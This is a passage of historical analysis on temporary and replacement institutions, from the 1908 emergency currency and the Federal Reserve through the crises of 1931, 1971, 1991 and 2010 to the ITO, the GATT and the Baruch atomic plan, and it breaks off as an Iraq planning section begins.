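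A bank that needed cash could take, say, $1 million of short-term business loans to a local association of national banks and receive up to $750,000 in notes that passed as ordinary money. The association checked the loans and shared liability for the notes. The bank paid a tax on the notes that rose with time, so it had a reason to return them when the danger was over.

The act also required the Treasury to print the notes in advance. Lofthus writes in *Protocols for Handling the Issuance and Redemption of Aldrich-Vreeland Emergency Currency* that the government's printers had to alter nearly 10,000 plates to make half a billion dollars' worth. For six years no bank asked for any as emergency currency. One official had warned that a bank that applied would be admitting weakness, and the economist J. Laurence Laughlin called the law "a Pandora's box of unknown possibilities for evil".

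### The commission's plan fails, but the reform passes

The National Monetary Commission (1912) interviewed bankers in England, France and Germany in the summer of 1908, held hearings across the United States, and commissioned studies of banking in more than a dozen countries. The currency had an expiry date, but the commission did not, and it was instructed only to report "at the earliest date practicable". In 1911 the House banking committee considered a proposal to abolish it (*Repeal of sections 17, 18, and 19 of the act*, 1911). The commission reported in January 1912.

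The report listed seventeen defects in American banking, starting with the lack of any way to pool reserves in a crisis. It proposed a National Reserve Association with fifteen regional branches. The proposal became known as the Aldrich Plan, after the commission's chairman, the Republican senator Nelson Aldrich. The banks would have chosen 39 of the association's 46 directors through several rounds of voting. Democrats attacked the plan as a bankers' scheme, and after they won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 1912, it never came to a vote.

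In December 1912, Carter Glass, a Democratic congressman, brought President-elect Woodrow Wilson an alternative plan, according to Financial History (2015). The Federal Reserve Act became law on 23 December 1913. It created twelve regional Reserve Banks under a board in Washington that the president appointed.

The new act closely resembled the Aldrich Plan in much of its machinery but was unrelated to it in theory, according to an essay in the same 1922 journal issue as Dodge's *The Aldrich-Vreeland Emergency Currency*. The theories differed because the act gave control to the government and the Aldrich Plan had given it to the banks. This is roughly what one would expect if elections decide who controls an institution and earlier drafting supplies the parts. According to the same essay, the act was also closer to several older bills than to Aldrich's, so the commission may deserve less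 credit than its volume of research suggests.

### August 1914

The Reserve Banks were not open when war began in Europe. Foreigners owned more than $4 billion of American railroad stocks and bonds, and they began to sell them and exchange the dollars for gold. The treasury secretary, William McAdoo, wanted to open the Reserve Banks early. Benjamin Strong, who would soon run the New York bank, argued that they did not yet have enough gold and that a failure would ruin their reputation. McAdoo instead persuaded the New York Stock Exchange to close on 31 July, and it stayed closed until December.

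He could also use the emergency currency. The 1908 act had set it to expire a month earlier, but Silber (2007), in *The Great Financial Crisis of 1914*, and Lofthus both say the Federal Reserve Act extended the law by a year. Congress had foreseen that the new system would take time to set up. Dodge thought Congress had instead revived the law after war broke out.

The stopgap still had to be amended. A bank could use it only if it had already issued ordinary notes worth at least 40 percent of its capital, and National City Bank in New York had issued only 16 percent. On 4 August Congress removed this restriction and raised the limit to $1 billion, and banks asked for $100 million within a week. Many state banks and trust companies used clearing-house certificates instead, because Glass had added a requirement that they join the Federal Reserve first.

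| | Panic of 1907 | Crisis of 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency currency issued | None | $385.6 million |
| Clearing-house certificates issued | $255.5 million | $211.8 million |
| Money supply in about the first three months, annual rate | Fell 11.6 percent | Grew 9.8 percent |
| Did banks limit withdrawals? | Yes | No |

Emergency currency outstanding peaked at $363 million in late October. The twelve Reserve Banks opened on 16 November, seven months after officials had chosen their locations, according to Ghizoni's *Reserve Banks Open for Business*. By mid-1915 banks had retired all but $200,000 of the emergency notes, and the rest belonged to a failed bank.

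Because the stock exchange was closed, it is hard to say how much of this success was due to the currency. Silber's best evidence comes from a year earlier. On the evening of 11 June 1913, when markets were nervous about tariff cuts, McAdoo announced that he would issue emergency currency to any qualifying bank that asked. None did, but the next day railroad shares rose more than 2.5 percent, their largest gain in six months. Clearing houses also helped. Jacobson and Tallman (2013), in *Liquidity Provision during the Crisis of 1914*, found that New York institutions that borrowed only clearing-house certificates ended the crisis with 15 percent more deposits.

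### The permanent institution does worse

The historian Elmus Wicker thought that if Congress had seen the 1914 crisis before it created the Federal Reserve, it would have regarded panics as a solved problem and seen no need for a central bank. The Federal Reserve's later record gives that view some support. When banks began to fail in large numbers in 1930 and 1931, it did not supply enough cash. Tallman and Jacobson (2015), in *The Federal Reserve System and World War I*, trace this failure to the institution's early years. Its officials spent 1914 and 1915 finding offices and building vaults, and after 1917 their main task was helping the Treasury finance the war. They also believed that the Federal Reserve's existence made panics impossible, so they saw little reason to study how McAdoo had stopped one.

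Silber argues that the emergency currency might have contained the crisis of 1930, because banks could draw on it when they chose, while the Reserve Banks could turn borrowers away. That seems too optimistic. Three-quarters of the banks that suspended business between 1930 and 1933 did not belong to the Federal Reserve, and in 1914 the emergency currency had gone only to national banks, which were required to belong. Many of the failing banks were probably also insolvent, so lending them cash would only have delayed their closure.

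Deposit insurance, which pays customers back when their bank fails, addressed panics by protecting depositors. Members of Congress introduced about 150 bills for it between 1886 and 1933, and none became law. The Senate included a version in its draft of the Federal Reserve Act in 1913, but negotiators from the two houses took it out. Eight states set up their own schemes after 1907, and all of them had collapsed by 1930, which strengthened the argument that insurance made banks reckless. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt had to close every bank in the country. Roosevelt and Glass, by now a senator, both disliked deposit insurance, but small banks and the public wanted it, and Representative Henry Steagall would not give it up. The Banking Act of June 1933 created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Its temporary fund covered up to $2,500 per depositor from January 1934, and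 Congress extended it before adopting a permanent scheme in 1935. Only nine insured banks failed in 1934.

### What a temporary law could do

The 1908 act passed seven months after the panic, when Congress could not have agreed on a central bank. A finished plan would have needed a majority for all its main parts, but the stopgap only required Congress to agree that the next panic should not be like the last. Because the temporary law did not depend on any one design, reform could continue after the Aldrich Plan failed. Most of the interim bodies of the 1940s, by contrast, were waiting for ratifiers to approve a treaty that negotiators had already written.

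The temporary law also covered the months when the new institution was hiring staff. The founders of 1787 had no such law, and the United States went nearly six months without a working Congress, from October 1788 to April 1789.

It is less clear that the expiry date forced Congress to act. Wilson pushed for the Federal Reserve Act partly because he expected easier credit to soften the effect of his tariff cuts, and Congress passed it six months before the currency was due to lapse. The date also created a risk, because without the extension the currency would have expired four weeks before the war. If Congress had set the currency to expire some time after the permanent institution opened, it would not have needed an extension.

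Congress could do all this by ordinary majorities in both houses, whereas the League's Covenant failed in the Senate despite a majority in favour. Governments that used the 1908 method in a treaty would need ratification twice, once for the stopgap and once for its replacement, unless they could set up the stopgap by executive agreement.

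## What happened when no replacement was ready?

In 1914 the United States got through a panic with a temporary law that Congress had passed six years earlier. Governments had no such stopgap in 1931, when a bank failure in Vienna set off runs on one European currency after another and the gold standard began to collapse. They also had no agreed replacement in 1971, when the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold, or in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up. In 2010 the countries that share the euro had no fund to support a member that could no longer borrow.

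### 1931: a lender that its members would not fund

The Creditanstalt, Austria's largest bank, announced its losses on 11 May 1931. According to EBSCO's *Credit-Anstalt Bank of Austria Fails*, the government guaranteed the bank's debts, but depositors withdrew their money anyway. Many used it to buy foreign currency, which drained the reserves of the Austrian National Bank. The National Bank asked the Bank for International Settlements, then a year old, for help, and it arranged a credit of 100 million schillings, about $14 million. Austria had used it up by early June.

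A dispute over a customs union obstructed the next loan. Austria and Germany had announced the union in March, and France opposed it. In *The Creditanstalt Crisis of 1931*, Gil Aguado (2001) draws on Bank of England documents to argue that France worsened the run on the schilling to force Austria to abandon the plan. The Bank of England then advanced £4.5 million on its own, as the foreign secretary confirmed in Parliament (Hansard 1931). It expected Austria to repay the money from a longer-term loan. Thirteen months later, experts had only recommended that governments guarantee such a loan (Hansard 1932).

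The BIS could lend so little partly because its founders had not meant it to rescue anyone. Flores Zendejas and Nodari (2023) found in *Central Bank Cooperation 1930-1932, A Reappraisal* that the founders wanted a clearing house, an advisory body and an agent for reparations. In July 1930 Pierre Quesnay, the BIS's general manager, did suggest a special agreement with central banks and private banks for crises too large for the BIS to handle alone. A Bank of England memorandum of January 1931, probably by Harry Siepmann, described an important bank getting into trouble, foreign lenders pulling out and distrust spreading to other banks, which is roughly what happened in Vienna four months later. Both men thought a great crisis unlikely, and neither had put an arrangement in place by May.

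On 13 June the BIS asked 24 central banks to pay into a Special Account, so that it could lend at once instead of collecting contributions for each rescue. Nine agreed. Together they offered between $8.8 million and $16.8 million, depending on how much of its $10 million ceiling the Federal Reserve used. That same month, Germany's central bank alone needed a credit of $100 million. All nine wanted a say in each loan, which would have brought back much of the delay the account was supposed to remove. The Dutch central bank first said its statutes did not allow it to join, and in August it blamed a lack of liquidity, although its reserves were well above the legal minimum. Gates McGarrah, the BIS's president, complained privately that the Dutch and Swiss central banks were "growing wealthier thanks to the miseries of others".

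The BIS's resources also shrank as the crisis grew. Its statutes allowed it to operate on its own account only in currencies on the gold standard, and Britain left gold on 21 September. Central banks under pressure were withdrawing their reserves from Basel. Their deposits fell from 870 million Swiss francs at the end of August to 464 million at the end of December, according to the BIS's *Second Annual Report* (1932). After sterling fell, the BIS turned down several central banks that asked for help.

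The economic historian Charles Kindleberger called the small size and late arrival of the Austrian credit disastrous. Flores Zendejas and Nodari reply that historians are judging the BIS by a job its founders never gave it. Both views can be right. The BIS estimated that all the emergency lending of 1931 came to about 5 billion Swiss francs, a tenth of the short-term international debt outstanding at the start of the year. The Special Account would have added little to that total even if every central bank had joined. A better procedure would have saved some days, but central banks had to protect their own gold and could not have promised enough money.

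Moessner and Allen (2010), in *Banking crises and the international monetary system in the Great Depression*, calculate that short-term international debt fell by 36 percent in 1931, partly because currencies lost value. Commercial bank deposits shrank by 26 percent in Germany that year and by 47 percent in Austria over two years. Between 28 September and 24 October, eight European countries introduced exchange controls to ration foreign currency. It is hard to say how much of this a richer lender could have prevented, because the depression had begun in 1929 and some of the banks were insolvent.

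Governments did not meet to write new rules until nearly 21 months after Britain left gold. Cables listed in the Office of the Historian's *Preliminaries to the International Monetary and Economic Conference* show that American diplomats were discussing a conference by May 1932, but it opened in London only on 12 June 1933. By then the United States had left gold too and wanted to be free to raise prices at home. France, still on gold, had rejected an American offer of a temporary truce on exchange rates and demanded a permanent one, according to *London Economic Conference of 1933*. Central bankers in London were close to a temporary deal when President Roosevelt's answer arrived. In *Wireless to the London Conference*, Roosevelt (1933) dismissed the deal as a "purely artificial and temporary experiment" and said that a sound economy at home mattered more to a nation than the price of its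 currency.

Roosevelt had a point, since countries that left gold early generally recovered sooner. But his message ended the attempt to agree on common rules, and the conference broke up in July. The three-country agreement of 1936 repaired part of the damage five years after Britain left gold, and the IMF opened more than fifteen years after Britain left.

### 1971: a gap that governments could live with

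Under the Bretton Woods system the United States sold gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce, but by the 1960s foreigners held more dollars than the American gold stock could cover. On 15 August 1971 President Richard Nixon stopped the sales, a step known as closing the gold window, and put a 10 percent surcharge on imports to push other countries to raise the value of their currencies.

This failure surprised few experts. Looking back after the oil shock of 1973, the Commonwealth Secretariat noted that people had understood the system's flaws for more than a decade, but that governments lacked the will to change its structure and patched it instead. Their one real reform allowed the IMF, from 1970, to create special drawing rights, a reserve asset that members could use alongside gold and dollars.

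The next patch came in December 1971, when ten governments met at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. They set new exchange rates, devalued the dollar to $38 an ounce of gold and let currencies move by up to 2.25 percent either way. The United States dropped its import surcharge but did not go back to selling gold. Britain gave up its new rate six months later. By March 1973, fifteen months after the agreement, the main currencies were floating, meaning that markets set their prices from day to day.

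Meanwhile the IMF had set up the Committee of Twenty, in which finance ministers represented all its members, to design a new system. Most of them wanted exchange rates that were fixed but easier to adjust, with special drawing rights as the main reserve. They could not agree on which countries should have to adjust. The Americans proposed using a country's reserves to determine when it had to act, whether it had a deficit or a surplus. This was close to Keynes's proposal to put pressure on creditor countries, which the United States had rejected in the 1940s. European governments cared more about making the United States pay for its deficits in something other than dollars.

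Oil prices then quadrupled, and no one could say which exchange rates would be sustainable. In June 1974 the committee accepted that agreement on a reformed system would take "some time" (Hansard, *Detailed statement of immediate steps*, 1974). It published an outline of the system it would have liked, along with steps governments could take at once. These included guidelines for managing floating rates, which Broida (1974) sent to the Federal Reserve's policymakers. The IMF's governors noted the committee's final report and thanked its members but did not adopt the outline.

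France and the United States reached a compromise in November 1975, and the IMF's members accepted it at a meeting in Jamaica in January 1976. Each country could choose its own exchange-rate arrangement, as long as it didn't manipulate its rate to gain an unfair advantage, and the IMF would monitor members' policies. The change took legal effect in April 1978. For the five years before that, most of the large members had been breaking the IMF's rules, with few consequences.

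Governments could manage without a replacement mainly because floating exchange rates need no treaty. Once governments stopped defending their rates, banks and traders set currency prices daily without any new institution, whereas governments in 1931 had replaced fixed rates with controls that choked trade. Leaving gold also let central banks lend freely to their own banks.

The other reason is that the IMF did not depend on the rule that had failed. As in the Suez crisis, it had staff and money available, and it found new work that its founders had not planned for. In 1974 and 1975 it borrowed from oil exporters and other countries with surpluses and lent the money to countries that could not pay for their oil. It made a large loan to Britain in 1976, and in the 1980s it managed the debt crises of Latin America.

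The lack of a replacement still caused problems. Exchange rates swung more widely than supporters of floating had predicted, and inflation was high for most of the 1970s. But inflation had been rising before 1971, and the oil producers contributed more to its later peaks than the missing rules did. No spiral of exchange controls and tariffs like that of the 1930s followed.

### 1991: a finished treaty, one day too late

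The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, had a replacement for the Soviet Union ready. In July 1991, after twelve hours of negotiations, he announced that the text of a new Union Treaty was complete (Los Angeles Times, *New Soviet Federal Treaty Completed*, 1991). The treaty would have turned the country into a looser, voluntary federation. The central government would have kept exclusive control of the armed forces and a single currency (Los Angeles Times, *New Deal for the Soviet Republics*).

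The signing was due to begin on 20 August. CVCE's *The 1991 coup d'état* (2011) names Russia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan as that day's planned signatories, while *Union Treaty* adds Belarus and Tajikistan and says that three more republics had promised to sign in September. Ukraine, the second most populous republic, had put off any decision until at least mid-September.

On 19 August a group of senior officials detained Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and declared a state of emergency. They wanted to stop the treaty, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes the planned signing as a key cause of the coup's timing. Negotiators had spent months winning over the leaders of the republics, but the people who ran the army, the police and the security service stood to lose power under the treaty, and they knew from the announced date how long they had to prevent it.

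The coup failed within three days but still ended the treaty's chances. According to the National Security Archive, the republics' leaders had now experienced sovereignty, worried about an assertive Russia and were trying to hold on to power. In early September, as one republic after another declared independence, Gorbachev and ten republics proposed a looser union. On 1 December more than 90 percent of Ukrainian voters backed independence. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed and founded the Commonwealth of Independent States. Eight more republics joined on 21 December, and Gorbachev resigned on the 25th.

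Signing the treaty on time probably would not have saved the union for long, since Ukraine might never have joined. But an orderly transfer of powers to the republics would at least have been possible.

The Commonwealth of Independent States was a forum for governments and could not compel them to act. Some handovers still went well, mostly where one state took full responsibility. Russia took over the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council within days. By 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent the nuclear warheads on their territory to Russia, after long negotiations in which the United States offered money and political assurances.

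The currency had no such successor. Only Russia could print rouble notes, but the other republics' central banks could still create roubles by lending to their own governments and firms. Each republic got the full benefit of its extra spending, while the inflation spread to everyone who used the rouble. The Union Treaty had provided for one currency under one central government, and nobody had a working plan for sharing it among fifteen. Estonia left the rouble zone in June 1992. In July 1993 Russia withdrew its older banknotes, and by the end of that year almost every other republic had left too.

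Prices in Russia rose about 26-fold in 1992, and in Ukraine about a hundredfold in 1993. The rouble zone was only one cause of this inflation. Russia had freed most prices in January 1992, and Ukraine's worst inflation came after it stopped using the rouble, when its central bank was printing money to cover the government's deficit. Trade between the republics also collapsed, partly because firms in one republic could no longer rely on payment from another.

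### 2010: a fund in one weekend

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which set the rules for the euro, provided for a central bank but deliberately left out a fund for governments that lost the ability to borrow. Under the treaty, members are not liable for one another's debts, and Germany especially feared that a rescue fund would reward careless borrowing. When investors lost confidence in Greece in the spring of 2010, the other euro countries arranged loans from their own budgets, and the IMF also lent money. Olli Rehn, then the European commissioner for economic affairs, recalled that this calmed markets for only a few days.

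ESM's *The €750 billion weekend*, a chapter in the permanent fund's own history, follows what happened next almost by the hour. Euro area leaders met on Friday 7 May and agreed that they needed a rescue scheme before Asian markets opened on Monday. Benjamin Angel, a European Commission official, wrote the first draft between two and six on Saturday morning. Under his plan the Commission could borrow about €60 billion against the EU budget. For larger sums, it wanted member governments to guarantee its borrowing.

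Germany refused. Maarten Verwey, then a Dutch finance ministry official, remembered that the Germans objected to guaranteeing the Commission, because that would give it control of the money, but not to guarantees as such. After midnight on Sunday, Verwey suggested that the euro countries set up a company of their own, outside the Commission's control, which would close after three years. The German delegation accepted, and the company became the European Financial Stability Facility.

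Little analysis went into the size of the euro area's 2010 rescue fund. Thomas Wieser, an Austrian official, thought €200 billion would be enough but asked for €400 billion because he expected others to cut the figure in half. Nobody cut it, and ministers then added €40 billion so that the total, with the Commission's €60 billion, would be a round €500 billion. They expected the IMF to contribute another €250 billion.

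The company did not legally exist until 7 June, according to CVCE, and it raised its first money in January 2011. In the meantime, the European Central Bank bought government bonds. It announced the purchases on the night of the agreement and began them the same day. Without them, the €750 billion would have been only a promise for some months.

The hasty design caused trouble later. The facility's credit depended on its guarantors, so a rating agency downgraded it in January 2012, days after downgrading France. Governments were also designing its permanent successor while the crisis continued. In October 2010 France and Germany announced that private lenders might have to share the losses in future rescues. Investors then demanded higher interest from Ireland, which asked for help the next month. Many officials blamed the announcement, although Ireland's banks were already in deep trouble.

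The permanent fund, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), opened in October 2012, 29 months after the weekend in Brussels. Its members were to pay in €80 billion of capital, and it could lend up to €500 billion. Markets had started to calm in July, when the central bank's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The ESM mattered to that promise because the central bank would buy a country's bonds without limit only if the country had accepted a rescue programme and its conditions.

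Five euro countries needed help in these years. The Greek economy shrank by about a quarter, and unemployment in the euro area reached 12 percent. If a rescue fund had existed in 2009, it could have lent earlier and spared governments some of the panic, but it could not have removed their debts. The spending cuts that lenders demanded also caused some of the damage.

### When improvisation works

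| Crisis | Plans at the time | What was missing | Length of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | Proposals for a crisis fund at the BIS | Money from creditor countries, then agreement on exchange rates | 5 years to a partial repair, over 15 to the IMF |
| 1971 | Partial reforms, then the Committee of Twenty's outline | Agreement on who should adjust | Over 6 years in law, much less in practice |
| 1991 | A complete treaty | Consent of the security forces, then of the republics | About 2 years until most republics had their own currency |
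| 2010 | Early ideas, no finished design | A fund, and agreement on who would control it | Months to the temporary fund, 29 months to the permanent one |

The table fits poorly with the claim that prepared designs decide what happens. The Soviet Union had the most complete design and broke up, while the euro countries had the least written down and kept their currency. In 1931, too, officials could describe the lender they needed, but the central banks with spare money would not provide it.

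The cases differed partly in whether the parties wanted the same outcome. In May 2010 every government in the negotiations wanted the euro to survive, and they were arguing about who would run the fund, which a clever legal form could settle overnight. In 1933 the United States wanted to be able to let the dollar fall while France wanted fixed exchange rates, and in late 1991 Ukraine's leaders wanted no union at all. More drafting would not have helped in either case.

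It also mattered whether some existing body could act before the negotiators finished. The BIS had to ask its members for money while they were trying to protect their own reserves. German banks closed 30 days after the BIS asked for contributions to the Special Account. After the coup, Gorbachev's government could no longer enforce decisions in the republics. The European Central Bank, however, could create euros and didn't need any parliament's permission to buy bonds. In 1973, any central bank could let its currency float by no longer defending its exchange rate.

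The euro countries' weekend is weaker evidence that improvisation works than it looks. Governments had negotiated the central bank's powers almost twenty years earlier, for a different purpose, and the bank had been running since 1998. The ministers could devise a company and agree on a sum of money in three days because the central bank was already there and could keep markets open until the company was ready.

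## Why did some finished designs go unused?

A coup stopped Gorbachev's completed Union Treaty the day before the first signatures were due. Most unused designs fail more slowly. In the 1940s American officials led the drafting of a charter for world trade and a plan to put atomic energy under international ownership. In 2002 the State Department commissioned studies on how to govern Iraq after Saddam Hussein. The United States carried out none of the three, although it was the strongest country in the world each time.

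### A trade charter that lost its friends

The founders of the IMF expected a sister organisation to deal with trade. Minkova (2025) explains in *Проблема ратификации Устава Международной торговой организации во внутриполитическом дискурсе США 1948–1950 гг* that governments put the monetary system first because America's allies were in such financial trouble. American and British officials therefore agreed on proposals for an International Trade Organization (ITO) only at the end of 1945, months after Congress had approved the IMF. In *The International Trade Organization*, Toye traces much of the design to Britain, the weaker partner. James Meade, an economist in the British government, had drafted a plan for many countries to trade under one set of rules, and it became the framework for talks with the Americans in 1943.

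The charter changed as more countries joined the talks. Eighteen met in London in 1946, and 56 in Havana in November 1947. Most of the 56 considered themselves underdeveloped, and delegates proposed some 800 amendments. They argued most about import quotas, which cap how much of a product may enter a country. Poorer governments wanted quotas to protect new industries, and the draft allowed this only if the ITO approved in advance. The Americans eventually offered automatic approval under certain conditions, such as when the industry had started between 1939 and 1948. Britain was almost alone in opposing this offer. In March 1948, 53 countries signed a charter of 106 articles that also covered employment, commodity prices, cartels and foreign investment.

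The concessions that persuaded countries to sign the charter of the International Trade Organization (ITO) in Havana created opposition to it in Washington. Protectionists, including the American Tariff League and producers of wool, glass and dairy goods, already feared that the ITO would let in more imports. The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the National Foreign Trade Council wanted freer trade, and they opposed the charter because its exceptions would let other governments keep their quotas and exchange controls. They also suspected that its clauses on full employment meant government planning. American companies had asked for a chapter protecting their foreign investments from expropriation, but the negotiated version arguably left them with less protection than before.

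Clair Wilcox, a senior American negotiator, had a good answer to these critics. In May 1948 he told a private meeting that the charter limited what other countries were doing or wanted to do, but stopped the United States only from doing things it had no intention of doing. Toye points out that Wilcox could not say this publicly without alienating the other governments that had to ratify the charter.

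The charter of the International Trade Organization (ITO) had some business support, including a committee that Minkova describes as having dozens of prominent businessmen, so the economist Douglas Irwin overstates the case in *Creating a Multilateral Trading System* when he calls such support nonexistent. But the main groups that had backed tariff-cutting powers in 1945 had changed sides, and Irwin doubts that any Congress would have approved a charter with so many organised opponents.

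Delay also hurt the charter. In January 1948 Will Clayton, who led the American delegation, told British officials that Washington was thinking almost entirely about the Marshall Plan and that the charter would be "crowded out" unless they finished it soon. Republicans controlled Congress that year, so President Truman waited for the November election, which the Democrats won. He sent the charter to Congress on 28 April 1949, thirteen months after the signing, and called it "the most comprehensive international economic agreement in history" (Truman Library, 1949). By then Clayton and Wilcox had left the government. Dean Acheson, now secretary of state, supported the charter but, in Toye's view, without Clayton's drive. Other governments were waiting too. In *The Havana Charter for an International Trade Organisation* (1949), the UK Board of Trade told the British Cabinet that ratification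 had been on hold for a year because of American inaction.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee never sent the charter to a vote, and the Korean War gave Congress more urgent work. In November 1950 State Department officials warned that a fight over the ITO could prevent renewal of the Trade Agreements Act, which let the president cut tariffs by agreement with other countries and was due to expire in seven months. Acheson proposed dropping the ITO. Notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Tuesday, November 21, 1950* (1950) show that John Steelman, a presidential aide, suggested offering to drop it in exchange for congressional votes for the rest of the trade programme. The White House announced the decision in December. Britain gave up on ratifying the charter the following February.

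### The stopgap that lasted 47 years

World trade still got rules, because negotiators had put part of the design into force before the charter was finished. In 1947 in Geneva, 23 countries agreed on 45,000 tariff cuts and on rules to stop governments from undoing the cuts by other means. They called this the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and meant the charter to replace most of its rules.

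Several delegations said that full ratification would take a long time. The negotiators therefore wrote a short protocol, reproduced in the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, under which eight governments promised to apply the GATT from 1 January 1948. It worked like this:

- Governments applied the tariff cuts in full, along with the rule that a concession to one country must go to all the others.
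- They applied most of the remaining rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, so no legislature had to change a law first.
- Any government could leave on 60 days' notice.

The GATT and the ITO make a useful comparison because many of the same officials prepared them at the same time and the texts overlapped. The GATT was narrower and didn't need a new vote in Congress. Truman put the American tariff cuts into effect by executive order, using powers Congress had already given him. Irwin thinks the Republican Congress might have rejected them in a vote. Truman still needed leading Republicans not to fight the GATT. Before the Geneva talks he had won over Senators Vandenberg and Millikin by ordering that future agreements include an escape clause, which let the United States withdraw a tariff cut that seriously hurt a domestic industry.

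The GATT also made the ITO easier to abandon. In the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1950), Acheson told American diplomats to explain that time had made some details of the charter obsolete and that other organisations' work had made others unnecessary. The GATT could carry on without the ITO, and the charter mattered less each year that it did. The interim commission that ran world health work before 1948 could not have carried on alone, and it had not weakened the case for a permanent organisation in this way.

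This convenience caused problems for decades. A Brazilian tax that discriminated against imports remained permissible in 1949 because it was based on a 1945 law that only Brazil's legislature could change. In 1989 a GATT panel was still interpreting the clause on existing laws, and remarked that the drafters had expected the charter to take over soon. The GATT's staff formally belonged to an interim commission that the Havana conference had created to prepare for the ITO. In 1955 governments negotiated a small organisation to run the agreement, but Congress did not approve it either.

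The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened on 1 January 1995. According to the WTO's *The GATT years*, governments had by then spent years getting around low tariffs through subsidies and market-sharing deals, and the GATT did not cover services. But trade had grown by about 8 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, so the ITO's absence can't have done great harm in its first two decades. Toye suggests that the ITO might have drawn in more poor countries, which came to see the GATT as a rich men's club, though he calls this speculative. Irwin suspects that the charter's exceptions might have given governments cover for new restrictions. Both guesses are hard to test because the people who signed the charter disagreed about what many of its clauses meant.

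### Who would own the uranium?

The plan for atomic energy was bolder than the trade charter. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last only three or four years. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought only an international agreement could prevent secret research and surprise attacks. In January 1946 the secretary of state asked Acheson, then his deputy, to chair a committee on the subject. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal, delivered what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer did the most to shape it.

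The consultants rejected a treaty that banned atomic weapons and relied on inspectors, because power plants and bombs use much the same materials. An inspector who found a government enriching uranium would have to guess why. The consultants proposed instead that an international authority should own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving safer work to individual countries. Inspectors would then not have to judge a government's intentions, because any national uranium mine would be a violation. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized those on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and plants on their own soil.

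Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *International Control*, Baruch's one major change was to enforcement. The report had left out penalties to avoid suggesting that the Americans distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violations and wanted to prevent permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing it.

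Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a draft convention that would ban atomic weapons and require governments to destroy existing ones within three months. The Soviet government also insisted on keeping the veto. Baruch's plan would let the United States keep its bombs until the control system worked, so the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and laboratories while only the Americans had atomic weapons. The Americans would have to give up their bombs under Gromyko's plan before anyone could check that other countries were not building them.

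By December, Baruch was pressing for a decision. Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked his inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil supported an immediate showdown. The commission nevertheless adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the commission could only advise the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In November 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, but this had no effect. The following September, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

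### Could any version have passed?

Critics of Baruch argue that he spoiled a chance of agreement. Acheson thought the veto clause would make Soviet agreement impossible, and the clause would have achieved little. If a great power seized the authority's plants, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a legal right to punish it would not make that decision much easier. The allies' complaints in December also show that a softer text would have had support.

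The Soviet vote was the one that mattered, and Soviet objections went well beyond Baruch's change to the veto. A New Zealand government report held by the National Library of New Zealand records that Andrei Vyshinsky, a senior Soviet diplomat, told the General Assembly that the authority would be an international trust dominated by the United States, which could always count on a majority of votes. He also complained that when the Soviet Union proposed inspections, the majority replied that they were useless unless the authority also owned the raw materials. International ownership came from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, not from Baruch, so dropping his change would have left in place the part that the Soviet government called a trust.

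Stalin had also ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and was unlikely to stop while the Americans had a monopoly. American politics made a better offer difficult. A study for the U.S. Congress notes that Acheson's committee had also insisted on moving step by step. In August 1946 Congress passed a law that restricted sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, so senators would have been very unlikely to ratify a treaty that required the United States to give up the bomb first.

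*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews work on both sides. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the years after the war as a rare time when great powers seriously discussed giving up a monopoly. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The two readings are compatible. Officials were unusually willing to consider radical ideas, but probably no agreement could have met both governments' minimum terms in 1946. A ban with periodic inspections of declared sites might have satisfied Moscow, but Acheson's consultants had already rejected that approach as unsafe.

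The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, did much less than the authority proposed in 1946 would have. It grew out of President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal of December 1953, which called for governments to give nuclear material to an international body for peaceful use. The agency never became the large fuel bank he described. It owned no mines, and it inspected only the facilities and materials that governments agreed to put under its supervision. It could report violations to the Security Council, where the veto still applied. The Soviet Union could join because it had its own bombs by then and membership did not threaten them.

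According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons but also produced much of today's system for limiting it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) became more important after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which required countries without nuclear weapons to accept its inspections. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep others from getting the bomb. The IAEA, the model for several proposals on AI, is a weaker replacement for a plan that had failed eleven years before the agency was founded.

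### Iraq: thirteen volumes for another department

The State Department began the Future of Iraq Project in 2002, as the American government prepared for war. Thomas Warrick, a department lawyer, organised more than 200 Iraqis, mostly exiles, into working groups on subjects such as justice, public finance, oil, electricity, water, health, local government and the armed forces. The department planned seventeen groups, though some never met. Their papers filled thirteen volumes.

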